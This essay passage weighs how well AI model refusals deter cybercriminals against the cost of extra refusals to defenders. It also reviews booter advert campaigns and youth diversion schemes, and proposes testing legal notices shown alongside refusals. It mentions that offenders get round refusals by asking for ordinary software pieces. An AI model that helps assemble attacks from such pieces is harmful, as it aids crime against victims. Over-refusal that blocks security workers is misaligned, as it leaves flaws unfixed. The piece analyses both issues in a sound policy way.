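Defenders need many of the same answers as attackers, so every extra refusal also hinders defenders. A skilled offender can usually get around a refusal by asking for ordinary software, while a security worker in a hurry gives up and leaves a flaw unfixed. Refusals can also push offenders towards open-weight models, where nobody sees what they are doing. A developer that lets a suspicious user continue for a while may learn who the victim is, but risks helping with the attack.

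The counterargument is that many casual offenders won't bother to get around safeguards. The complaints on criminal forums and the refusals in RAND's trial show that safeguards hinder people, but they don't show that anyone gave up crime. RAND's participants had agreed to spend hours on the task, and forum members who lost interest would not have stayed to complain.

Friction should work best on people with the weakest motives, such as a schoolboy who would use a nudify tool one click away but wouldn't search the dark web for one, and worst on people who hope to earn a living from crime. Safeguards mostly failed to stop the man in Addis Ababa, but he is only one person, and nobody counts the people who give up at the first refusal.

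Refusing to write complete attacks while answering narrow technical questions is a reasonable compromise, because it withholds the most from beginners, who need a complete attack, and the least from defenders. It will do little to stop organised groups, against which monitoring and arrests matter more. Developers could test the deterrent effect by varying how strictly they treat borderline requests and counting how many users rephrase, leave or move on to harmless work.

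### Steering young hackers away from crime

Measures outside AI have the clear advantage of not depending on which model a young person uses. One example is the programme that British police offer some young hackers. Owen Flowers turned it down, but one refusal is little evidence about those who accept.

The best evidence on deterring beginners comes from adverts. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied a campaign in which the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts for six months from December 2017. People in Britain who searched for booters, the paid services that knock websites offline, saw a notice that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Something else could have caused the difference, since the agency didn't choose the countries at random, but the result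 suggests that many customers were casual enough for a warning to deter them. The study also found that shutting down individual booters reduced attacks only briefly, and that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

The evidence specific to hacking is weaker for programmes aimed at young people the police have already caught. The Dutch scheme Hack_Right gives young first offenders training and a mentor from the security industry, instead of or alongside ordinary punishment. Its published evaluation uses interviews and case files, which can show how the scheme works but not how much it reduces reoffending.

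For youth crime in general, Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018) combined 19 evaluations of schemes in which police divert young people from court. They estimated that if half of those who went through the usual process reoffended, about 44 per cent of those diverted would. The gain is modest, but diversion leaves no criminal record and usually costs less. The gain may not carry over to hackers, who can return to the same chat groups the same evening. Diversion is also unlikely to help with someone whose criminal record is as long as Thalha Jubair's.

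Diversion is the only measure here that offers young amateurs something in return for stopping, though it does nothing about a fraud ring in Lagos or a ransomware developer in Russia. AI services could build it into their refusals: when a model refuses to help with an attack, it could display a short notice about the law and a link to legal hacking contests. A developer could show the notice to a random half of the users it refuses and compare how many in each half try again within a month. Some would only move to another service, so the developer would have to ask other services to look for them, but this would still be a better test than any that AI companies have published on deterring young hackers.
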